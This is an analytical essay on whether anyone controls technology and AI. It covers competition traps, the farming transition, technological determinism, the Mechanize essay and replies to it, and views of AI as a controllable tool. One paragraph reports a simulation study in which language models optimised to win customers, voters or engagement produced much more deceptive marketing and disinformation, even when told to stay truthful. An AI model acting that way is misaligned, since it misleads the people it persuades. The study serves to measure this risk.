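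Farmers who cared more about the lake than about profit might prevent this, but competition can also remove them. On the big lake, a lone farmer who kept filtering after everyone else had stopped would lose $299 a month and eventually have to sell, probably to someone who dumps. After a few years all the owners might be dumpers, even if no farmer had changed their mind. Alexander gives the example of a crowded island of rats. Those that stop making art and spend the time looking for food raise more young, and after enough generations no art is left, although the rats never decided to abolish it.

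Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. He personifies the system to show how little it resembles a person. Competitive pressure is a force that would keep pushing firms towards whatever wins, even if winning ruined them all.

Nintil objects that pure dilemmas of this kind are rare, because people usually deal with the same neighbours repeatedly, care about some of them and can talk to each other. Alexander imagines a country whose rules require everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to kill anyone who refuses or complains. Everyone hates the rules, but nobody dares to be the first to break them. Nintil replies that somebody would complain at a family dinner, the family wouldn't kill them, and the idea would then spread from one group of friends to another.

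Incentives change if the two farmers face the same choice every month. Suppose each farmer filters as long as the other does, but dumps permanently once the other has dumped. Dumping now gains a farmer $100 this month and loses $100 every month after. It pays only if a dollar next month is worth less than 50 cents to the farmer today, which might be true of someone about to sell the farm. With a thousand farms, the same threat is far too indiscriminate, since one cheat or one broken filter would make everyone dump. The trap is therefore most dangerous where competitors are numerous, hard to monitor and easy to replace.

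Alexander also listed things that hold competition back: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want. The last resembles the dependence on workers, customers and citizens that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

Competition for approval can also make AI systems more deceptive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The results come from simulations, and they don't show that rivals who all behave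 this way end up worse off, which the full trap requires.

### The case of agriculture

Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the kind of process that pollutes a lake also produced one of the largest changes in history, the move from foraging to farming. Farming yields more food than foraging from the same area of land, so farmers could support larger populations, and they tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

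Archaeologists can test two parts of this story, that farmers displaced foragers and that farmers' health was worse. The evidence for displacement in Europe is good. Early farmers began to arrive from the Aegean and western Anatolia about 8,600 years ago, and their DNA differs substantially from that of the hunter-gatherers already there. According to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025), this finding decisively shifted a long debate towards migration, although the newcomers later mixed with local foragers. Some foragers may also have learned to farm. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025) cites earlier estimates that such learning accounts for between none and about 40 per cent of the speed at which farming spread.

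DNA alone can't show whether the farmers fought for the land or outnumbered the people living on it, but either would count as competition. The evidence from Europe also does little to explain how farming began. The first farmers had no farming neighbours, so they can't have started because of pressure from other farmers.

The evidence on health is more mixed. In the 1980s, researchers found that after the change to farming, people in many places became shorter and their bones showed more signs of disease. Later studies have largely confirmed this, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021), though in some places height stayed the same or rose slightly for a while. The likely causes of the decline are famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh,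 Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe, also notes that the pattern varies by region.

Skeletons are hard to interpret. Bones without signs of disease might belong to a healthy person, or to a frail one who died before the disease could leave a mark. Archaeologists call this the osteological paradox, and *Child development, physiological stress and survival expectancy in prehistoric fisher-hunter-gatherers* describes how it limits what they can infer about health in the past. Damage could be more common in farmers' bones partly because more sick people survived for longer.

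Short stature is also ambiguous evidence of poor health. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) suggests that early farmers in the Mediterranean may have been shorter partly because their bodies put energy into having more children instead of growing. If so, they were healthier than their height implies. But this would fit Assadi's account rather well, since competition favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it improves their lives.

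Assadi says most people would probably have refused farming if they could have chosen for everyone, but nobody can test this. Some might have accepted worse health in return for stored grain and a large family. Nintil thinks the case is an example of ignorance more than of a trap, because people who understood diet could have farmed, eaten well and not fought. Knowing about diet might have prevented some of the malnutrition, but even foragers who knew everything about nutrition could have lost their land to more numerous neighbours.

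### Whether competition will decide the future

Assadi's main concern is whether something similar could happen again. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition causes the world to develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, but it must be persistently and significantly different from what the most powerful actors would have chosen before the competition began. The definition excludes compromises that fully satisfy nobody and competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election.

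This could happen in two main ways. If technology stopped advancing, the practices that were winning at that point might remain dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what decision-makers want, so that even if they later gained the power to choose, they would no longer choose what people wanted at the start. For example, digital minds that can be copied and modified might gradually lose any trait that doesn't help them at work, including, in an extreme version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consciousness.

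Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A single government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want.
- **Strong coordination.** States or other groups could restrain themselves by agreement. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves.
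- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence were much easier than attack, a community could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders may have kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them.

None of these is easy to achieve or necessarily safe. A world government could become a tyranny with no rivals to challenge it. States have trouble binding themselves to their promises, and new technology may help cheats as much as inspectors. The task in a 2015 programming contest was to write software that would appear to verify nuclear warheads but secretly accept fakes. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

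Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. If competition is bound to decide the future whenever all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 70, 60 and 50 per cent. Multiplying them gives 21 per cent. This is a minimum because a world government, for instance, might exist and still fail to restrain competition. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or loses power to AI systems first, the figure falls to about 19 per cent.

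Setting all three probabilities at 20 per cent would bring the minimum below 1 per cent, to 0.8 per cent. This is more optimistic than it may look, because the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards have already failed. They may have failed because states distrust each other, and that distrust would make the next failure more likely.

The weak point is the assumption that competition takes over whenever the three conditions are missing. Arguably all three are missing today, but Assadi accepts that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. Constitutions and religions also last for centuries, though competition doesn't obviously favour them.

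He answers that this freedom may be temporary. Many people now live far above subsistence and can bear some disadvantages, and technology changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate uncompetitive institutions. If growth and invention slowed down, competition could eliminate them. That is plausible, but it makes his argument a warning about the long run and gives little reason to think that no one is in control now.

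### Technology as evolution

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee argues against "digital creationism", the belief that technology is the product of deliberate, top-down design. After 40 years of writing software, Lee came to think that programmers mostly supply the mutations in a process of evolution. He argues that their tools, code libraries and programming languages affect the product more than their decisions do, and that the culture around it strongly influences whether it succeeds. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, in which boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats. Badly made boats sank before anyone could copy them, so the sea determined the boats' design. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

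Technology also changes its users, who then change the technology, a process Lee calls coevolution. His argument requires only that technology's makers don't choose its direction, not that the direction is fixed. In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) argues that even if every design decision were ethical, there would be little assurance against bad outcomes. He therefore expects little from laws that only constrain companies. Privacy laws, for example, have given people pop-ups to click through, and most people still give up their privacy. Lee concluded in the earlier essay that people never had control of technology, but by 2024 he had softened this to "not really".

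The comparison with evolution leaves out much of what designers do. Genetic mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, but a boatbuilder changes a hull because the last one rolled too much, and can reject a bad design on paper before building it. Nintil makes a similar point about capitalism, arguing that evolution could do nothing about an approaching meteorite, while people can see it coming and act.

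Even if all variation were blind, whoever did the selecting could still have a lot of control. Dog breeders don't design genes, but they can get smaller dogs by choosing which puppies to breed. Software companies do something similar when they test two versions of a page and keep the one that holds people's attention longer. Teenagers may have decided which version won, but the company chose to measure attention and could have measured something else. Competition limited that choice, because a rival that held attention better might have taken the company's users. The payoff table explains this limit better than the comparison with mutation does.

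Unforeseen results also don't show that nobody is in control. A doctor often can't predict how a patient will react to a drug, but can watch what happens and adjust the dose. Similarly, Facebook's managers could fail to foresee its effect on elections and still control which advertisements it accepts.

Lee does think people can nudge technology, just as gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker. But a supertanker whose crew steers it this way is under control, even though it turns slowly. Lee's stronger objection is that technology has no such crew, because the idea of nearly eight billion people collectively controlling anything is absurd. Each company might control its own product well while the industry as a whole produced a result that none of them wanted, as happened to the two fish farmers and their lake.

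## The view that technology follows its own course

A civilisation that nobody steers might drift in any direction, but some writers argue that technology, or the economic system behind it, gives history a particular direction. This family of views is usually called technological determinism. Its proponents believe that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. They needn't deny free will, and most accept that people decide many of the details.

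### Machines, markets and efficiency

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, was among the first to apply Darwin's theory to technology. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch in June 1863, he argued that machines evolve by a process like natural selection, because people keep and improve the ones that serve them best and abandon the rest. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. But the more useful machines become, the more people spend their lives building and tending them. Butler predicted that people would end up like horses and dogs, dependent but well treated, because machines would still need someone to feed and repair them. He then called, not altogether seriously, for people to destroy every machine, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already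 begun.

That last inference is too quick. People can't give up wheat either, but wheat doesn't control them. A steam engine had no goals, so people who depended on it could lose options without coming under its control. Butler's better point is that people chose each improvement without ever choosing the combined result.

Karl Marx thought the pressure came from the economy. He wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) credits this remark with launching the modern debate. A year later, in the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Friedrich Engels described the factory worker as an "appendage of the machine". Unlike a craftsman, who sets his own pace, a factory worker has to keep up with an engine and needs so little skill that almost anyone else could do the job. Marx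 argued in *Capital* (1867) that the factory owner isn't free either, because an owner who refuses to buy a faster machine will lose business to rivals who buy it. He therefore thought that workers who smashed machines had picked the wrong target, and that machines could serve people well under a different economic system.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought a different economic system would change little. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used the word "technique" for every method that people adopt because it is efficient, including bureaucracy and advertising as well as machinery. Once people can measure which of two methods works better, he argued, nobody really chooses between them. A hospital that learns that one operation saves more patients than another will switch to it, and a surgeon who prefers the old one will have to defend it by its results. Appeals to custom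 or beauty fail because nobody can measure either. But a method is efficient only relative to a goal. A farm can aim for the most grain per worker, per hectare or per litre of water, and each aim favours different methods. Ellul's argument therefore also requires that people abandon goals they can't measure for ones they can, which is often true in large organisations but much less so in families or friendships.

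The German philosopher Martin Heidegger doubted that people should want to master technology. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), he accepted the common description of technology as a set of means, which leads most people to conclude that they must control it. But he thought this description missed what is distinctive about modern technology, which is a habit of seeing everything as stock waiting for use. A power company sees the Rhine as a supply of water pressure, and eventually people see each other as human resources. In his view, someone who tries to master technology treats it as one more thing to manage, and so spreads the outlook they hoped to escape.

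Even if Heidegger was right, a parliament could refuse permission for a dam. He worried about which goals people can still imagine, and the ability to set goals is half of being in control. But he offered no way to test whether the outlook he described is as widespread as he supposed.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed several of these ideas in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) without claiming that machines have a will. He used the term "reverse adaptation" to describe how people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. A school that buys a standard test, for example, may begin to teach whatever the test measures. Technologies also come with requirements. Cars are of little use without roads, fuel and traffic laws, so adopting them commits a society to many other decisions that nobody discussed. The problem need not be permanent in this account, since people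 could examine such commitments before making them. Dotson (2015) builds on Winner's work by asking how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. This belief can help bring those technologies about, because a legislator who expects a technology to arrive regardless has little reason to debate it.

### A fixed sequence of inventions

Marx's remark about the mills contains two claims: that inventions come in a fixed order, and that machines determine what kind of society uses them. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) examines them separately.

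Heilbroner, an economist, thought there probably was a fixed order, at least for the technology of production. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. A useful engine needed large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to one. They depended on a metalworking industry, which depended on specialised trades and a long accumulation of capital. Heilbroner also noted that several inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, that technology rarely makes leaps (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700), and that experts can often predict its general course decades ahead. He considered his case plausible but not proven.

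Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effect on society. Hand-mills suited craftsmen who worked at home and chose their own hours, while steam-mills needed workers who arrived at the factory on time and managers to supervise them. Yet the Soviet Union and the United States used similar machinery under opposite systems of ownership. He concluded that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager.

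Society also influences which inventions succeed. French and then English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method failed in both countries for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner therefore accepted only a "soft determinism". He also thought it applied mainly to one historical period, when markets had unleashed technical change and the public bodies that might direct that change were still rudimentary. If he was right, technological determinism could stop being true.

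### What simultaneous invention can show

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, hours ahead of Elisha Gray. The legal dispute lasted until 1879 and cost millions of dollars, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). If Bell had never lived, people would almost certainly have had telephones at about the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives other cases of people reaching the same idea independently, such as Newton and Leibniz, who each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace, who each arrived at natural selection.

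In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics attacked the list for being vague about what makes two inventions the same. Almost any two inventions can count as the same if the description is loose enough. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all have some claim to the light bulb, but whether they invented the same thing depends on whether "light bulb" means any glowing wire in a glass bulb or a lamp that a household could afford to use every evening.

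There is also a statistical problem. The psychologist Dean Simonton reanalysed the list, and Kelly (2010) takes the result to mean that inventors are more or less interchangeable. But a pattern of coincidences can arise by chance even when many inventions are far from inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined blindfolded people picking apples from a tree. Suppose there are 1,000 ripe apples and 1,000 pickers, and each picker reaches for one at random. Some apples attract several hands and others none. If μ is the average number of hands per apple, the chance that exactly k hands reach a given apple is approximately

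P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. Read an apple as a possible invention and a hand as a successful inventor, and it gives the following:

| Average number of inventors (μ) | Nobody invents it | One person does | Two or more do | Share of actual inventions with two or more inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

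In the top row, 42 per cent of the inventions that people make have more than one inventor, even though people miss more than a third of the possible inventions. There could therefore be a long list of coincidences even if luck played a large part in which inventions get made. To learn how close inventions come to being inevitable, we would need to know what proportion of all inventions had several inventors, which a list of coincidences alone can't show.

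The historical record also omits some cases in which several people were close to the same discovery, because rivals who were months away often drop the work when someone else publishes first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that many discoveries with a single discoverer would have been made by others too if nobody had announced the result. These omissions lower the recorded share of discoveries made by more than one person, while loose descriptions inflate it, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

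In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton also suggested that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. Both conditions held for Bell and Gray. They knew the same science and worked in the same country, where telegraph companies would pay well for improvements. Their near-tie is good evidence that no individual inventor controls when a technology arrives. It is much weaker evidence of what people would have invented if their society had wanted something else, because a society can influence what its investigators concentrate on.

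A better test is to compare societies that had no contact with each other. *Progression of the Inevitable* argues that technology would follow much the same path if history ran again, and one of its three kinds of evidence is the order of inventions on different continents. The other two are independent invention and trends that continue despite attempts to change them, such as the steady increase in the power of computer chips. But even if the continents did follow similar paths, that would not explain why people adopted what they invented.

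### How competition could give technology a direction

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered such an explanation in a 2015 article. At the time, historians and sociologists of technology used "technological determinism" mainly as a term of criticism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe recalled learning as a doctoral student that no serious scholar held the view. He replied that people were using the term for several different claims, some of them quite reasonable.

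One version of this view is that people pursue political aims through design. Paris has long, straight boulevards partly because they made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Dafoe calls this technological politics, and it gives the planner more control while taking some from the rioters. Technological momentum means that a system is hard to leave once people have invested in it, though they may have had a real choice early on. Americans found this after building spread-out cities for cars. Other determinists stress unintended consequences, which can force changes on a society without moving it in a consistent direction. Writers such as Ellul describe technology as a force with a logic of its own. Only this last claim implies that history has a direction regardless of what people want, and critics had reason to object that it lacked a mechanism.

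Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depended on how closely they looked. Those who studied a single laboratory or product found people arguing, changing their minds and choosing between designs, while those who studied centuries found long trends that hardly anyone had planned. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some see that wind makes ripples, and others that falling stones make waves. Someone who measures the sea's height around the world notices that it rises and falls with the position of the Moon. It would be a mistake to dismiss this pattern because the Moon has no visible connection to the water, but the theory of tides became much more convincing once gravity explained the pattern.

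In Dafoe's theory, military and economic competition plays the part of gravity. He calls the theory military-economic adaptationism, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Different groups use technology in different ways, and on a small scale they can do more or less as they like.
2. Every way of life needs resources to maintain itself and to spread.
3. Some group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger in war.
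4. Its neighbours can copy the technology, or refuse and gradually lose trade, territory or independence.
5. After enough time, most surviving groups have adopted it, including those that would have preferred the old way of life.

Other scholars had argued that technology only makes new actions possible and doesn't force anyone to take them. Dafoe answers that pressure from rivals forces people to take them. This pressure works even when wars are rare, because people anticipate them. Governments reform their armies before anyone invades, just as aircraft designers use wind tunnels so that they don't have to learn everything from crashes. A historian reading cabinet minutes may therefore find only ministers' belief in national greatness, even though fear of defeat helped form that belief.

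Japan is Dafoe's main example. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, put gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Dafoe overstates the case when he says that Japan lost the technology, because villagers kept many old matchlocks. But Japan did largely stay out of the arms race that was transforming Europe. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns, demanded trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government sent people abroad to study Western industry, and within a few decades Japan was a major power.

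The case fits the theory well, but it also shows that a society can hold out for a long time. Japan did so for about two centuries, helped by the sea around it. The pressure the Japanese faced in 1853 came partly from a government's decision, as well as from an impersonal force. The United States government had a goal, sent a fleet to achieve it, and could have decided otherwise. Even after Japan's government gave in, it chose which foreign institutions to copy and kept the emperor. Competition made it very hard for Japan to remain without modern ships and factories, but it didn't determine everything else about the country.

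Dafoe accepts that military competition is weaker now than it was for most of history, but he thinks that fear of falling behind a rival still motivates governments. His theory therefore predicts that societies will differ most in technologies that give little advantage, or that rivals can't easily use against them, and least in those that decide wars or make whole economies richer.

### The Mechanize essay

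A bold recent statement of determinism comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They reject the popular image of humanity as a ship's captain choosing a course. They conclude that someone will inevitably build AI that replaces workers completely, so the only real choice is whether to help it come sooner. The essay ends by advertising jobs for software engineers. This commercial interest doesn't refute the argument, but the conclusion gives engineers with doubts about the work a reason to do it anyway.

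Barnett and colleagues support this view with independent inventions, such as the process for making aluminium that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic and without knowing of each other. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, cities with street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Modern AI seems to fit the pattern too. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Dafoe similarly argues that the main ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to use them, and that once computers were cheap, almost any doctoral student could have found the ideas.

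Obvious counterexamples include the decline of nuclear power in the United States and the restraint shown so far on human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and dams could replace it. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing can replace them, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain also failed to keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries in the early nineteenth century, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s. Any advantage from human cloning would take decades to appear, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view. They claim only that people can't permanently forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, which is a narrower claim than the picture of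 the stream suggests.

They expect AI to be such a technology because it can remove the need for workers altogether. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there. Firms that use AI only to assist their workers will therefore lose to firms that replace theirs. This is the same competition trap that leads firms to dump waste, but Barnett and colleagues think the result would be good because automation would bring abundance and new medical cures.

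### Replies to Mechanize

Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, first attacks the essay's historical claims. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never harnessed them to carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The Romans made unusually durable concrete, and later builders lost the recipe for well over a thousand years. These cases count against the idea that societies at a similar stage always reach the same solutions. They count less against Dafoe, because no neighbour conquered the Aztecs thanks to carts, and the societies that eventually conquered them did have wheels.

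Drago's best example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised them anyway because of the harm that fossil fuels did, and engineers improved them until they could compete on price. Barnett and colleagues could answer that this is just another case of people switching between substitutes, but people had to create the substitute first, while the market still favoured coal. When a harmful technology is hard to resist because it has no substitute, people can sometimes work on one. Drago wants AI developers to do this by building tools that make workers more productive, and thinks demand for such tools will be greatest while ordinary people still have money to spend. He also has an interest in the outcome, as a co-founder of another technology company, Workshop Labs.

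He also complains that Mechanize's theory is unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology, that shows it was inevitable, and if they don't, its advantages can't have been decisive. The narrower claim does have this weakness, but it could be tested if its defenders said in advance which technologies offer an overwhelming advantage and how many years of restraint would count against the claim. Cloning shows why a time limit matters, because without one they could call any refusal a delay.

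Drago also argues, less successfully, that people who really believed in an inevitable outcome wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. But Barnett and colleagues claim only that the outcome is fixed, and they openly hope to reach it sooner. They can consistently believe it is inevitable and still recruit people to speed it up.

Kulveit objects that Mechanize treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. Humanity might become better coordinated, and a civilisation that could act on its intentions could also choose among possible technologies. Most of Mechanize's examples of failed restraint come from rival states with few ways to check on each other or enforce an agreement. New inventions could make both easier, so the growth of technology could increase people's control over it as well as reduce it. Heilbroner expected something like this when he limited determinism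 to a time when public control was weak. However, Kulveit shows only that coordination could improve, and it would have to improve before the technology in question arrived.

Sociologists known as social constructivists raise a different objection, that a technology has no single natural form. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycle in the late nineteenth century, when several designs competed. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled penny-farthing partly because it was fast and dangerous, while many women and older riders wanted something they could mount without climbing. Air-filled tyres first appeared as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists saw no need for them until riders using them began to win races. Which bicycle counted as best depended on who was riding it and why. *Creativity of Technology*, by the philosopher Junichi Murata, notes that constructivists usually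 reject social determinism as well as technological determinism, so they aren't claiming that society can make whatever it likes.

The constructivist studies show that designers had real alternatives and that users' purposes helped to decide between them, though a determinist can reply that nearly everyone still ended up with the low, chain-driven bicycle. Dafoe's theory would also predict that users had this influence, because no country was going to lose a war over its bicycle designs. The choice between AI designs may matter much more to competition, and designs that suit people may then survive only if they are nearly as competitive as their rivals.

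### From invention to use

Even if Mechanize is right that someone will build AI able to do every job, the invention alone doesn't determine how people will use it. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, yet their main conclusion, that AI will take over virtually all jobs, is a claim about use. They need something like Dafoe's mechanism to show that the invention will lead to that use, and the mechanism doesn't apply equally to every use.

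Two countries might both have AI systems that can run factories and decide court cases. If one of them bans AI from its factories, its goods will cost more, and before long it may struggle to pay for its army. If it bans AI from its courts, trials will be slower and more expensive, but its rivals will gain little. Competition therefore pushes countries strongly towards automating factories but only weakly towards automating courts. It has even less influence on who owns the factories. Sweden and Singapore are both rich and use much the same technology, but the Swedish government spends a far larger share of national income than Singapore's does.

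Heilbroner used the Soviet Union to show that the same machinery can serve different societies. A determinist might reply that it collapsed in 1991, partly because its economy couldn't keep up, so perhaps competition selects political systems too, but more slowly. That is a fair reply, but the collapse ruled out one way of organising an industrial society and left many others. The process also took most of a century, and a determinist who has to wait that long can't tell people now which uses of AI they can't prevent.

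Delay can also change the result. Dafoe points out that people could have invented the seat belt before the car, which would have avoided decades of deaths even though both inventions were bound to arrive. He thinks this is hard to arrange deliberately, because someone has to find two workable paths, predict where each leads, and persuade people with money to take the better one. But this difficulty doesn't mean that there is only one path.

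*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay whose author doesn't want the United States to stop AI progress unilaterally, argues that it matters a great deal whether liberal democracies control the technology. Mechanize's essay barely addresses this. Even if full automation is coming, people have reason to care who owns the machines, who can switch them off and whether everyone else keeps a vote that counts. Some of those arrangements may be very hard to change later, because the people who lose out may no longer have any labour to withhold.

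## The view that AI is a tool and its owners are in control

Some critics hold that AI controls nobody, because an AI system does what people build and deploy it to do. In their view, talk of AI taking control draws attention away from the people who own these systems and can switch them off. Suppose a health insurer uses a model to assess claims, and a patient is told that "the system" has refused to pay for her operation. The insurer's managers bought that system, decided how doubtful a claim must be before the model rejects it, and could relax that threshold at any time.

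### The people behind the machine

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, defends this view in an essay for the Internet Governance Project. The physicist Max Tegmark had asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks. Mueller answers that people decide which tasks machines perform.

Mueller distinguishes three orders of control. In first-order control, a single organism or machine adjusts its behaviour to serve a purpose, as a guided missile does when it homes in on the target its user chose. Second-order control arises when many people depend on one another and so produce languages, laws, bureaucracies and prices, which then coordinate what everyone does. Third-order control is public policy. If enough people dislike the results of second-order control, and their political institutions allow it, they can act together to change the rules. He thinks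 AI merely replaces some human calculation in the first two orders. In his view, it has no purposes of its own, because only living things do, and it doesn't free legislators from ignorance or self-interest.

Mueller's second order closely resembles Hayek's spontaneous order, so it has no goal of its own and isn't control in the sense of steering. Mueller himself says that no individual directly controls such a system. Anyone who follows his advice to "always look for the human(s) behind the machine" may therefore find thousands of people, none of whom chose the outcome.

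Mueller also argues that autonomous weapons don't eliminate human control or responsibility, since people built the machinery and chose the type of target. He is right about responsibility, but people can be responsible for something they no longer control. In 2020 AI-powered drones attacked soldiers in Libya's civil war, and a UN report said the drones could attack without a data link to their operators. An operator without a data link cannot call the drone back if the soldiers surrender, just as someone who has fired a rifle cannot call back the bullet. Mueller compares a drone that kills the wrong people to a runaway train, but we blame a railway company for a runaway train because it should have kept control and didn't.

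### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument less on what machines are than on how technologies spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, but they reject the idea that AI will determine its own future.

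Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide whether to use them, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. They argue that harm and benefit come mostly at the later stages, where many people can refuse or change the technology. For example, a doctor who lets a chatbot make a diagnosis can still be sued for malpractice and is still bound by a professional code. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they cite a survey in which the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

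Adoption has been much faster in software, where AI now writes most of the code. In the 2026 Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent on building, but the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved, and the number of employed software engineers is still growing.

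Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. A model might be capable of running a power station, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it. They conclude that people can control AI systems without first giving them good goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Banks similarly try to hire honest cashiers, but they also limit the cash in the drawer and count it every evening.

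*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a follow-up essay, explains why slow adoption doesn't support this conclusion about safety. A hospital needs years to reorganise around a new tool, but a criminal can start using it to attack the hospital's computers immediately. The case for safety therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how well society can withstand successful attacks.

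Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to automate AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new organisation that will try to measure progress towards such automation. They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote in their first tests, but that progress has been rapid on tasks whose results are easy to check.

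The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan himself describes a future in which chief executives may leave most of their big decisions to AI. An executive who approves a hundred recommendations in a row is still in control if she would notice and stop a bad one. If she has no independent way of judging the advice, her signature establishes whom an injured customer can sue but has no effect on what the company does. Keeping people at the "decide" and "deliver" stages of work therefore preserves their control only if they can tell good work from bad.

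### What talk of control can hide

Mueller treats AI as an instrument that takes on whatever purpose its user has. Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, a chapter subtitled "Will to Power in AI", agree that people can control AI but deny that it is neutral. They sort views of AI by two questions, which give four positions:

| | AI is value-free | AI is value-laden |
|---|---|---|
| **People can control it** | Instrumentalism: a neutral tool | Critical theory: a product of social power, which people can change |
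| **People cannot control it** | Determinism: a technology that follows its own course | Substantialism: a technology that imposes its own values |

Hipólito and Podosky, who defend critical theory, argue that if AI seems out of control to most people, it is because someone else controls it, with motives that may not match the public interest. The patient whose claim the insurer rejected would probably agree, since she has no control over the system but the insurer's managers do.

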